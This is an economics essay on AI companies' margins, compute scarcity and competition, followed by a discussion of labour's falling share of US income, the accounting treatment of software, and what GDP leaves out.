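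| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

The third-quarter figures and the ratios for the last two quarters come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, and the first-quarter figures follow from the half-year totals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, notes that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Its net losses are far larger than its operating losses, at $23.3 billion in the third quarter alone, but most of that reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which isn't a cost of making or running AI.

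Prices of open models offer a rough check on the 85% figure. Since many companies compete to run these models, their prices should be close to what they cost to run. Nagle and Yue found open models 84% cheaper than closed ones, so if closed models cost about the same to run, the companies that own them keep about 84% of the price after running costs. The match could be partly coincidence, since the two figures cover different years and groups of companies, and closed models may cost more to run.

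If Anthropic had charged only the cost of serving, customers would have paid about 15 cents for tokens that sold for a dollar, and nothing would have been left to fund the next model. This is Arrow's conflict between access and payment on a large scale. But 15 cents probably understates the cost to society of one more request when chips are scarce, because a chip serving a customer can't train a model at the same time, and replacing it on short notice is expensive.

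Whether the remaining 85 cents are rent depends on when one measures, as with the programmer who sold licences. Once a model exists, nearly all of it looks like rent, but over the life of the company much of it pays for research. Anthropic's operating loss, by contrast, understates what its current models earn, because it includes the cost of developing the next ones, which are much more expensive. In the first nine months of 2025, the company spent $4.4 billion on all its compute, including what it used to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, it had about $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving tokens. Even allowing for researchers' pay and spending in late 2025, the models on sale in early 2026 had probably earned back much more than they cost.

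### Scarcity moves to hardware

Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Some premium for short-term contracts would be normal even without a shortage, but a company that buys this much at the higher price evidently couldn't get enough at the lower one.

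Anthropic's commitments to future spending, including deals signed after the quarter ended, total about $895 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. The payments for the first twelve months, $69.8 billion, are slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Customers have signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases, and many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can survive a bad year, but it couldn't keep making these payments for long without much higher revenue.

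These contracts also determine who bears the risk if chips become plentiful. In theory, chip owners earn a scarcity rent only while demand exceeds capacity. But a cloud company that has sold its capacity until 2040 at today's prices can keep charging them after the shortage ends, as long as its customer can pay. Investors have also had doubts about the hardware business. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which supply computing power for AI, fell by more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared infrastructure spending with the revenue it brings in.

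The supply of AI computing power is growing very quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate at which nobody could add land. Yet Anthropic spent 4.8 times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Spending and computing power are different measures, and Anthropic has grown faster than most of its rivals, but the comparison shows how supply can more than double in a year and still fall short of demand.

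The shortage also affects people who may never use AI. AI chips need large amounts of memory, which manufacturers could otherwise sell to makers of phones and computers. The market research firm IDC says supply agreements and firm orders for AI now take up about half of available memory capacity. It forecasts that the average price of a smartphone will rise by about 29% in 2026, and that shipments of phones and of personal computers will each fall by about 14% (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). If so, phone buyers as a group would spend about 11% more and get fewer phones.

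Poorer buyers are likely to lose most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Part of the 29% rise in the average price comes from there being fewer of these cheap models, so the price of an identical phone may have risen by less. Someone who can't afford a phone because the memory went to a data centre faces scarcity as Robbins defined it, even though the AI model's weights can still be copied for free.

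### How long a lead lasts

A company can charge far above its running costs only while rivals offer nothing as good, and leads in AI don't last long. In December 2025, the ten most popular models on OpenRouter accounted for about 60% of its use, and none of them existed in February. A year later, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap is larger for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI measured a lag of more than half a year in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

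If a model costs $4 billion to train and its owner can charge a premium for only four months, the model has to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs to recover its training cost. If rivals catch up in two months, it has to earn $2 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its serving costs by an average of about $2.3 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so a lead of a few months can be enough in a market this large. The premium also seems to outlast the lead, since many customers keep paying for closed models after an open model matches them on tests.

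Rivals can sometimes avoid repeating the original research by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which engineers call distillation. The larger model's owner can keep the weights secret but has to provide answers to earn anything from it. Anthropic charges $20 for a million tokens of output from Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models, so a billion tokens would cost $20,000 before any discount. The imitator would still need to pay for chips, engineers and other data, but the answers are a small expense for a company that trains models.

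Sellers can ban imitation in their contracts and cut off customers who break the rules, but they then lose the revenue from those customers. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That figure covers every kind of violation, and it isn't clear how much of it, if any, came from companies training rival models.

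Large customers can also build on open-weight models instead of buying from closed-model companies. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. Customers can also switch between closed models. Sacra cites a report that the legal software company Spellbook shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so it could lose a significant amount if a few of them moved their spending elsewhere.

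By autumn 2026, competition had begun to lower Anthropic's prices. The company gave up $600 million between two quarters, which is only about 3% of its third-quarter revenue but happened in three months. The earlier thousandfold fall in prices suggests that the rent on any particular level of ability disappears within a year or two. A company can keep earning rents by releasing better models, but how much it keeps depends on what it has to spend to stay ahead. In Romer's model, companies keep entering until research spending uses up all the rents. Anthropic's accounts are roughly consistent with that so far, though three quarters of rapid growth can't show whether the pattern will continue.

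### First copies for a few dollars

Customers buy tokens to produce something else, often new information. For some kinds of research, the first copy of that information has become very cheap to produce. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. A typical problem would have taken a world expert up to about a day.

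If that expert's day is worth $600, the model's $3 calculation costs one two-hundredth as much. But a physicist may need to check the answer before relying on it. An hour of checking would cost $75, bringing the total to $78, about an eighth of the old cost. Several of the model's correct answers were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The problems were also well defined, so a physicist had already decided what was worth calculating.

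Information of this kind can be valuable to many people at once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK that effectively halves the strength of its keys. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model worked for 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000, and one copy of the result was enough to warn everyone who might have used HAWK. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

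The $100,000 doesn't include the researcher's time or the cost of training the model, and it covers only a search that succeeded. If nine similar searches found nothing for every one that succeeded, each useful result would cost $1 million. Many public research budgets could still cover that. Public funding matters here because an attack on a published standard is hard to sell, since everyone learns of it once the designers do. Arrow expected private firms to neglect this kind of research, and a lower first-copy cost makes it much easier for a government or a charity to pay for it.

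Both examples suit AI unusually well. A physics calculation has a definite answer, and cryptographers can check an attack by following the steps.

### More code than programs

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match, even though software should be close to the ideal case, because programmers can test much of their work by running it.

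Weak links could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a release used to take 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent on design, testing, reviews and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours, and the whole release takes 77. The team can then put out 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 56% unless the other work also got faster.

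This example fits the figures but doesn't prove that weak links explain them. The 180% is the largest of the increases in coding, so comparing it with the 30% may exaggerate the gap. Programmers may also be putting more into each release, or writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, such as a tool that one person uses for a week. Those gains would be real but wouldn't increase the number of releases.

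The number of downloads depends on how many programs people want as well as on how many exist. Someone who already has a good calendar app has little reason to install another, and AI hasn't reduced the time it takes to try one out. New programs may therefore mostly take users from one another, as in the market where a hundred programs divide the revenue that one used to earn.

Businesses face a similar delay in using AI itself. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis write in the journal version of their paper, as quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, that the applications that would turn AI's abilities into usable products "remain in their infancy", except in a few industries. Cheaper tokens reduce only part of what a hospital spends to have AI handle its appointments, because it also needs software that works with its records, staff who know when to step in, and somebody to take responsibility for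 mistakes.

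## National statistics: what information has done to wages, profits and output

Firms were investing heavily in information long before they began buying AI. Software, research, and original films, books and music rose from 8% of US investment in 1947 to 27% in 2017, according to *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2019). Labour's share of income fell over the same period. Economists disagree about whether information caused the fall, partly because they disagree about how to measure that share.

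### Labour's share at a record low

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of non-farm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share fell by 1.6% over the year, or about 0.9 percentage points, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

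By another measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income earned in the country in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

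The two measures differ partly in how they treat self-employed people's income. If a taxi driver who owns her car makes $50,000 a year, some of that is pay for driving and some is a return on the car. The 49.6% figure counts none of it as labour income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees, so if an employed driver would earn $40,000 for the same hours, it counts $40,000 as labour income. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, prefers to assume that her income divides between labour and capital in the same proportions as income in the rest of the economy. If labour gets 60% there, $30,000 of her income counts as labour income.

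The latest figures may also change. Barr's figure of 52.8% for the second quarter used data from before an annual revision, and the bureau now lists the third quarter's 53.0% as the record low. It plans another update on 8 December.

Pay still rose as labour's share fell. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0% more than consumer prices, while output per hour rose 2.1%. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, on his blog econjared, the economist Jared Bernstein quotes figures showing that since the end of 2019 hourly wages have risen 3% after inflation and profits 50%.

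### How software became capital

In 1999 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, began to count a firm's spending on software as investment, like spending on machinery. Until then it had treated software as a running cost, like electricity. In 2013 it made the same change for research and artistic originals. Both times it recalculated the figures for earlier years.

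Suppose a firm earns $100 after paying its suppliers and spends $60 of that on wages, including $10 for programmers who write software for its own use. Under the old rule, the firm's income is $100 and labour's share is 60%. The new rule counts the software as part of the firm's output, which raises its income to $110. Statisticians count the extra $10 as income for the firm's owners. Wages are still $60, so labour's share falls to about 55%.

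The new rule produces a downward trend in labour's share only because spending on software and research has grown faster than the economy. If firms had always spent the same fraction of their income on software, the rule would lower labour's share by about the same amount every year. In the 2020 version of their paper, Koh and colleagues conclude that the rule accounts for the whole decline. On their measure, labour's share fell from 54.2% in 1947 to about 51.0% in 2017. When they treated software, research and artistic originals as running costs again, the trend disappeared. The decline came from research before the 1980s and has come from software since.

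Koh and colleagues also question whether all the extra income belongs to capital. Programmers at a new company often accept low wages in return for shares, which makes part of the company's later profit a delayed payment for their work. In a survey cited in the 2019 draft, founders and employees of young start-ups owned 52% of their companies on average. If half of the $10 in the example were counted as pay, labour's share would be 59% instead of 55%.

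In *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization*, Simcha Barkai (2021) disputes the main result, pointing out that Koh and colleagues fit one straight line to nine decades of data. Labour's share was mostly stable for much of that time and then fell from the early 1980s, a change that a single line obscures. Koh and colleagues had also looked at companies alone from 1975 to 2010, and again found no significant fall when they treated software and research as running costs.

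Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025), in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline*, add the objection that software depreciates quickly, so firms have to spend a lot just to replace it. In 2017 US businesses invested $829 billion in software, research and artistic originals, while their existing stock of these assets lost $714 billion in value. The table uses Koh and colleagues' figures to show how much depreciation matters.

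| Employees' pay as a share of income in US private industries | 1947 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Before depreciation, software and research as running costs | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| Before depreciation, software and research as investment | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| After depreciation, software and research as running costs | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| After depreciation, software and research as investment | 55.6% | 58.6% |

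The figures leave out what self-employed people earn from their work, so the levels in 1947 and 2017 aren't comparable. But they still show the difference between the two rules. In 2017 the new rule lowered labour's share by 2.5 percentage points before depreciation was subtracted, and by only half a point afterwards.

How much of the fall the rule explains also depends on which measure is used. Koh and colleagues' economy-wide measure fell by about three points, and the rule can account for a fall of that size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure has fallen by at least seven points from its post-war range, of which the rule would account for two or three.

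### Large firms, market power and housing

Labour's share can also fall because customers move to firms that pay out less of their income in wages. Suppose one retailer pays out 40% of its income in wages and its rivals pay out 70%. If the first retailer grows from 30% to 60% of the industry's income, labour's share falls from 61% to 52%, even though no firm has changed how it divides its income.

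In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that sales in the United States and abroad became more concentrated in a few firms, and that labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. They used US census records on individual firms since 1982 to separate changes inside firms from shifts between them. The shifts between firms accounted for most of the fall.

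Software may be one reason a few firms pulled ahead. In *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024), Maarten De Ridder treats software as a fixed cost that makes each further unit cheaper to produce. A $10 million scheduling system costs a chain with 1,000 shops $10,000 a shop, but it costs a chain with ten shops $1 million a shop. In his model, the firms that are best at using software undercut the others. New firms then hold back, because even a better product may not beat the leader's price. Productivity rises at first, but its growth later slows as fewer firms try to innovate. De Ridder fitted the model to data on French and American firms and found that software could have produced these trends, although other causes might have as well.

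In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), Matthew Rognlie found that the long-run rise in capital's share of income since 1948, after depreciation, came entirely from housing. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, so when rents rise, the income counted as capital's rises too. On this view, much of what looks like a gain for owners of machines or software went to homeowners, many of whom are workers.

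Tax law has also moved some income from wages to profits in the statistics. Bernstein describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, consultants and other professionals who own the firms they work in. Tax changes made it cheaper for them to take their earnings as profit instead of salary. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in labour's share to this relabelling.

### Which explanations fit the evidence?

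The housing explanation fits the long-run figures better than the recent ones. Karabarbounis calculates that labour's share of the whole economy fell by 1.8 percentage points per decade between 1996 and 2022, or by 2.0 points excluding housing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which also excludes owner-occupied housing, is at a record low.

Karabarbounis compared 20 US industries before and after 2004 and found that labour's share fell in 16 of them. Almost all of the national decline happened within industries, so a shift from factories to services doesn't explain much of it. This is compatible with Autor and colleagues' findings, because the firms that grew took sales from others in the same industry. The decline also extended beyond technology companies. Labour's share fell by about 12 points in manufacturing and by about 7 in the industry that includes software and media.

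Labour's share has also fallen in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies. Karabarbounis argues that declines in such different countries probably have a common cause, and he considers technology the most plausible one, though he notes that many economists disagree. He also thinks the worldwide pattern is evidence against explanations based on measurement. That argument is weaker for the measurement of software and research, because international accounting standards changed in the same way as the American ones.

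It is harder to tell whether the income went to profits from market power or to ordinary returns on capital. Economists usually calculate pure profit as what remains after wages and the cost of capital, which nobody observes directly. Suppose a firm has an income of $100, pays $60 in wages and owns $300 worth of equipment. If investors need 10% a year to cover interest and depreciation, the cost of capital is $30 and pure profit is $10. At 8%, the cost is $24 and pure profit is $16.

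This helps to explain why careful studies reach opposite results. Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* found that the shares of both labour and capital fell while pure profits rose. Some capital could be information that the accounts miss, but to explain most of the rise in profits, this missing stock would have to be much larger than all the capital the accounts do count. *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) uses individual companies' accounts to estimate that pure profit has held steady at about 18% of GDP, and that most of labour's lost share went to capital.

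Large firms' growing share of sales is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation, but it doesn't show whether those firms gained by being cheaper or by facing less competition. AI can't have started a decline that began around 2001, but it may have contributed to the latest fall, partly through the accounting rules. If a company spends $10 billion developing a model for its own use, and statisticians count this as research, they add roughly $10 billion to output and to capital income, even if the company never earns the money back.

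### More computing, less income for computers

The share of US private business income that goes to the owners of computers is smaller than it was in 2000, though one would expect it to have grown if information technology had simply taken over the economy. Jones and Tonetti show that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the price of computing has dropped by enough to reduce the share.

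When computing power and other inputs are complements, adding more computing power can reduce the total income from it. A delivery company with twice as much computing power can plan better routes, but it still needs the same vans and drivers, so the extra computing is worth much less to it than the first batch. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 and computing power doubles while everything else stays the same, its price falls by three-quarters, so total income from computing halves. If σ were above 1, the price would fall by less than half and that income would rise.

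With σ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in computing power relative to other inputs would have cut computers' share from 4.3% to less than 0.01%. The actual fall was much smaller. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, better machines lower the share and automating more tasks raises it, so if σ is that low, businesses must have found many new uses for computers. Because new uses raise the share, its fall is good evidence that σ is below 1. But it is weak evidence of how far below, because a σ just under 1 with few new uses would fit the data equally well.

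Nobody has yet published figures showing whether AI reversed the decline in 2025 and 2026, but a rough calculation shows how much it would take. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, and business accounts for about 77% of it. For computers' share of business income to rise from 3.0% back to 4.3%, they would have to earn about $300 billion more each year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year. Several other companies were buying on a similar scale, so a reversal is plausible. However, part of that spending pays for electricity and buildings, and some of the chips may be abroad.

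Announcements of AI investment can make the change in computers' share of income look larger than it is. A firm that spends $100 billion on chips adds the full amount to investment in the year it buys them. If the chips lose 30% of their value a year and investors want a 5% return, the chips need to earn about $35 billion in the first year, and only that sum counts towards computers' share of income.

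Even a clear reversal wouldn't prove that computing had stopped being a complement. A chip shortage raises chip prices, and AI has given computers new tasks. Either could raise the share while σ stayed below 1. Better evidence would be a share that kept rising for years after chips became plentiful and businesses stopped finding new uses for them.

### How much innovators keep

Computers' falling share does not show who benefited from cheaper computing. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations to society, and that nearly all the rest goes to customers through lower prices.

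Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a shirt from $10 to $9. If the inventor's firm then sells the shirt for $9.07, it keeps 7 cents of the dollar saved and customers get 93. Rivals gradually learn the method, so the firm's 7 cents shrink while customers' savings grow. If the innovator keeps a fraction a of the savings at first, that fraction shrinks at a rate d, and people discount future savings at a rate r, the innovator's share of the total value is

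a × r ÷ (r + d)

From the relation between productivity and profits in US non-farm business between 1948 and 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially keep around 7% of the gains from their innovations. He judged that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. At a discount rate of 9%, for example, innovators would keep 2.2% of the present value of the gains. The 20% figure is uncertain, but a different one couldn't change the conclusion much, since innovators would keep only 7% even if rivals never caught up.

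The estimate of *a* is more open to question. Nordhaus treated all productivity growth as the result of innovation, including improvements from public research or from workers learning on the job, many of which nobody could have charged for. If improvements that nobody could have charged for made up half of the total, the firms that did try to profit from their inventions kept about 4.4% of the value. The 2.2% also covers only profits above a normal return, so it excludes researchers' salaries and the ordinary return on money invested in research.

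The figure is an average for the whole economy, and a drug company with a strong patent may keep far more. The data also end in 2001, about when labour's share started to fall. If large firms have since become better at protecting their advantages, the value of a may have risen.

A company can earn high profit margins while capturing only a small share of the social value of its innovations. Anthropic's 85% margin is based on the price of its tokens and the cost of serving them. Nordhaus compared profit with an innovation's total value to everyone, including people who use it decades later, after the price has fallen close to cost.

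### Software worth thousands of times its cost

Open-source software is an extreme case, because its creators give everyone the right to copy it. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that the most widely used open-source programs would cost $4.15 billion to rewrite from scratch. They estimated that these programs are worth $8.8 trillion to the firms that use them, about 2,100 times as much.

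They reached the lower, supply-side figure by counting lines of code, estimating how many hours programmers would need to write them, and multiplying by wages. For the higher, demand-side figure, they used data on which programs firms run to estimate the cost if each firm had to write its own copy. A program that costs $1 million to write and is used by 2,000 firms therefore adds $1 million to the lower figure and $2 billion to the higher one. The ratio between the two totals is roughly the average number of firms using each program, weighted by the program's cost.

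The $8.8 trillion measures how much duplicated work sharing avoids, not what firms would pay. If open-source software disappeared, a few companies would write a given program and sell licences, rather than 2,000 firms each writing their own, and some firms would manage without it. The loss would probably be far below $8.8 trillion, but it would still be large, because a price above the cost of copying would exclude some users.

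The lower figure covers only writing the code again, now that everyone knows what the finished program should do. It excludes the original programmers' work in discovering which designs worked, and the work of fixing the code for as long as people use it.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up the market value of what an economy produces, so a good with a price of zero adds nothing to it directly. If a company stops paying $1 million a year for a database program and switches to a free one that works as well, measured investment falls by $1 million. The company still has an equally good database, and it has $1 million to spend on something else. If it spends that money, GDP recovers but still does not include the value of the free database.

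Some free services also enter the national accounts through advertising. If a carmaker pays a search engine $100 to reach customers, the accounts treat the $100 as a cost of selling cars. The amount reflects what the carmaker will pay for attention and need not be related to what searching is worth to users.

Price indexes, which statisticians use to separate growth in output from inflation, can capture some improvements in products. If a computer costs the same as last year's model but works twice as fast, statisticians can record a fall in the price of computing. This is much harder for something new, such as the first online map, because it had no price the year before.

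Economists can use choice experiments to estimate the value of free digital goods. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues did this for a proposed supplementary measure called GDP-B, and calculated that including Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. That is noticeable in an economy growing at about 2%, but the estimate is based on how much money users would demand to give up the service, and it leaves out any harm the service does.

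GDP also leaves out the consumer surplus on ordinary goods such as bread, but the omission is more noticeable when the price is zero.

### Small shares of GDP and high share prices

A small share of GDP doesn't show that something is no longer scarce. Agriculture averaged about 1.2% of US output between 1987 and 2021, according to Karabarbounis's figures, yet growing food still takes land and water that have other uses. An industry's share reflects the price of one more unit multiplied by the quantity sold. An essential good such as food can therefore have a very small share when people already have plenty of it, though a bad harvest would quickly raise its price. Software and computing have small shares partly for the same reason.

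A high stock-market value is even weaker evidence of abundance. A company's shares are worth what investors expect it to earn, and it can earn well above its costs only if something stops others from supplying the same thing. Open-source programs save firms huge sums but have no share price, because nobody can charge for copies. Investors may value a chipmaker highly because they expect chips to stay in short supply, or a software company because they expect its copyrights or its hold on customers to last.

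Investors can also overestimate the profits from making something abundant. Nordhaus called a later version of his paper *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, after the mistake of an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and values the result at the old price of gold. The alchemist may make a fortune by keeping the recipe secret and selling a few ounces a year, but if everyone learns it, gold becomes little more valuable than lead and the benefit goes to buyers of jewellery and electronics.
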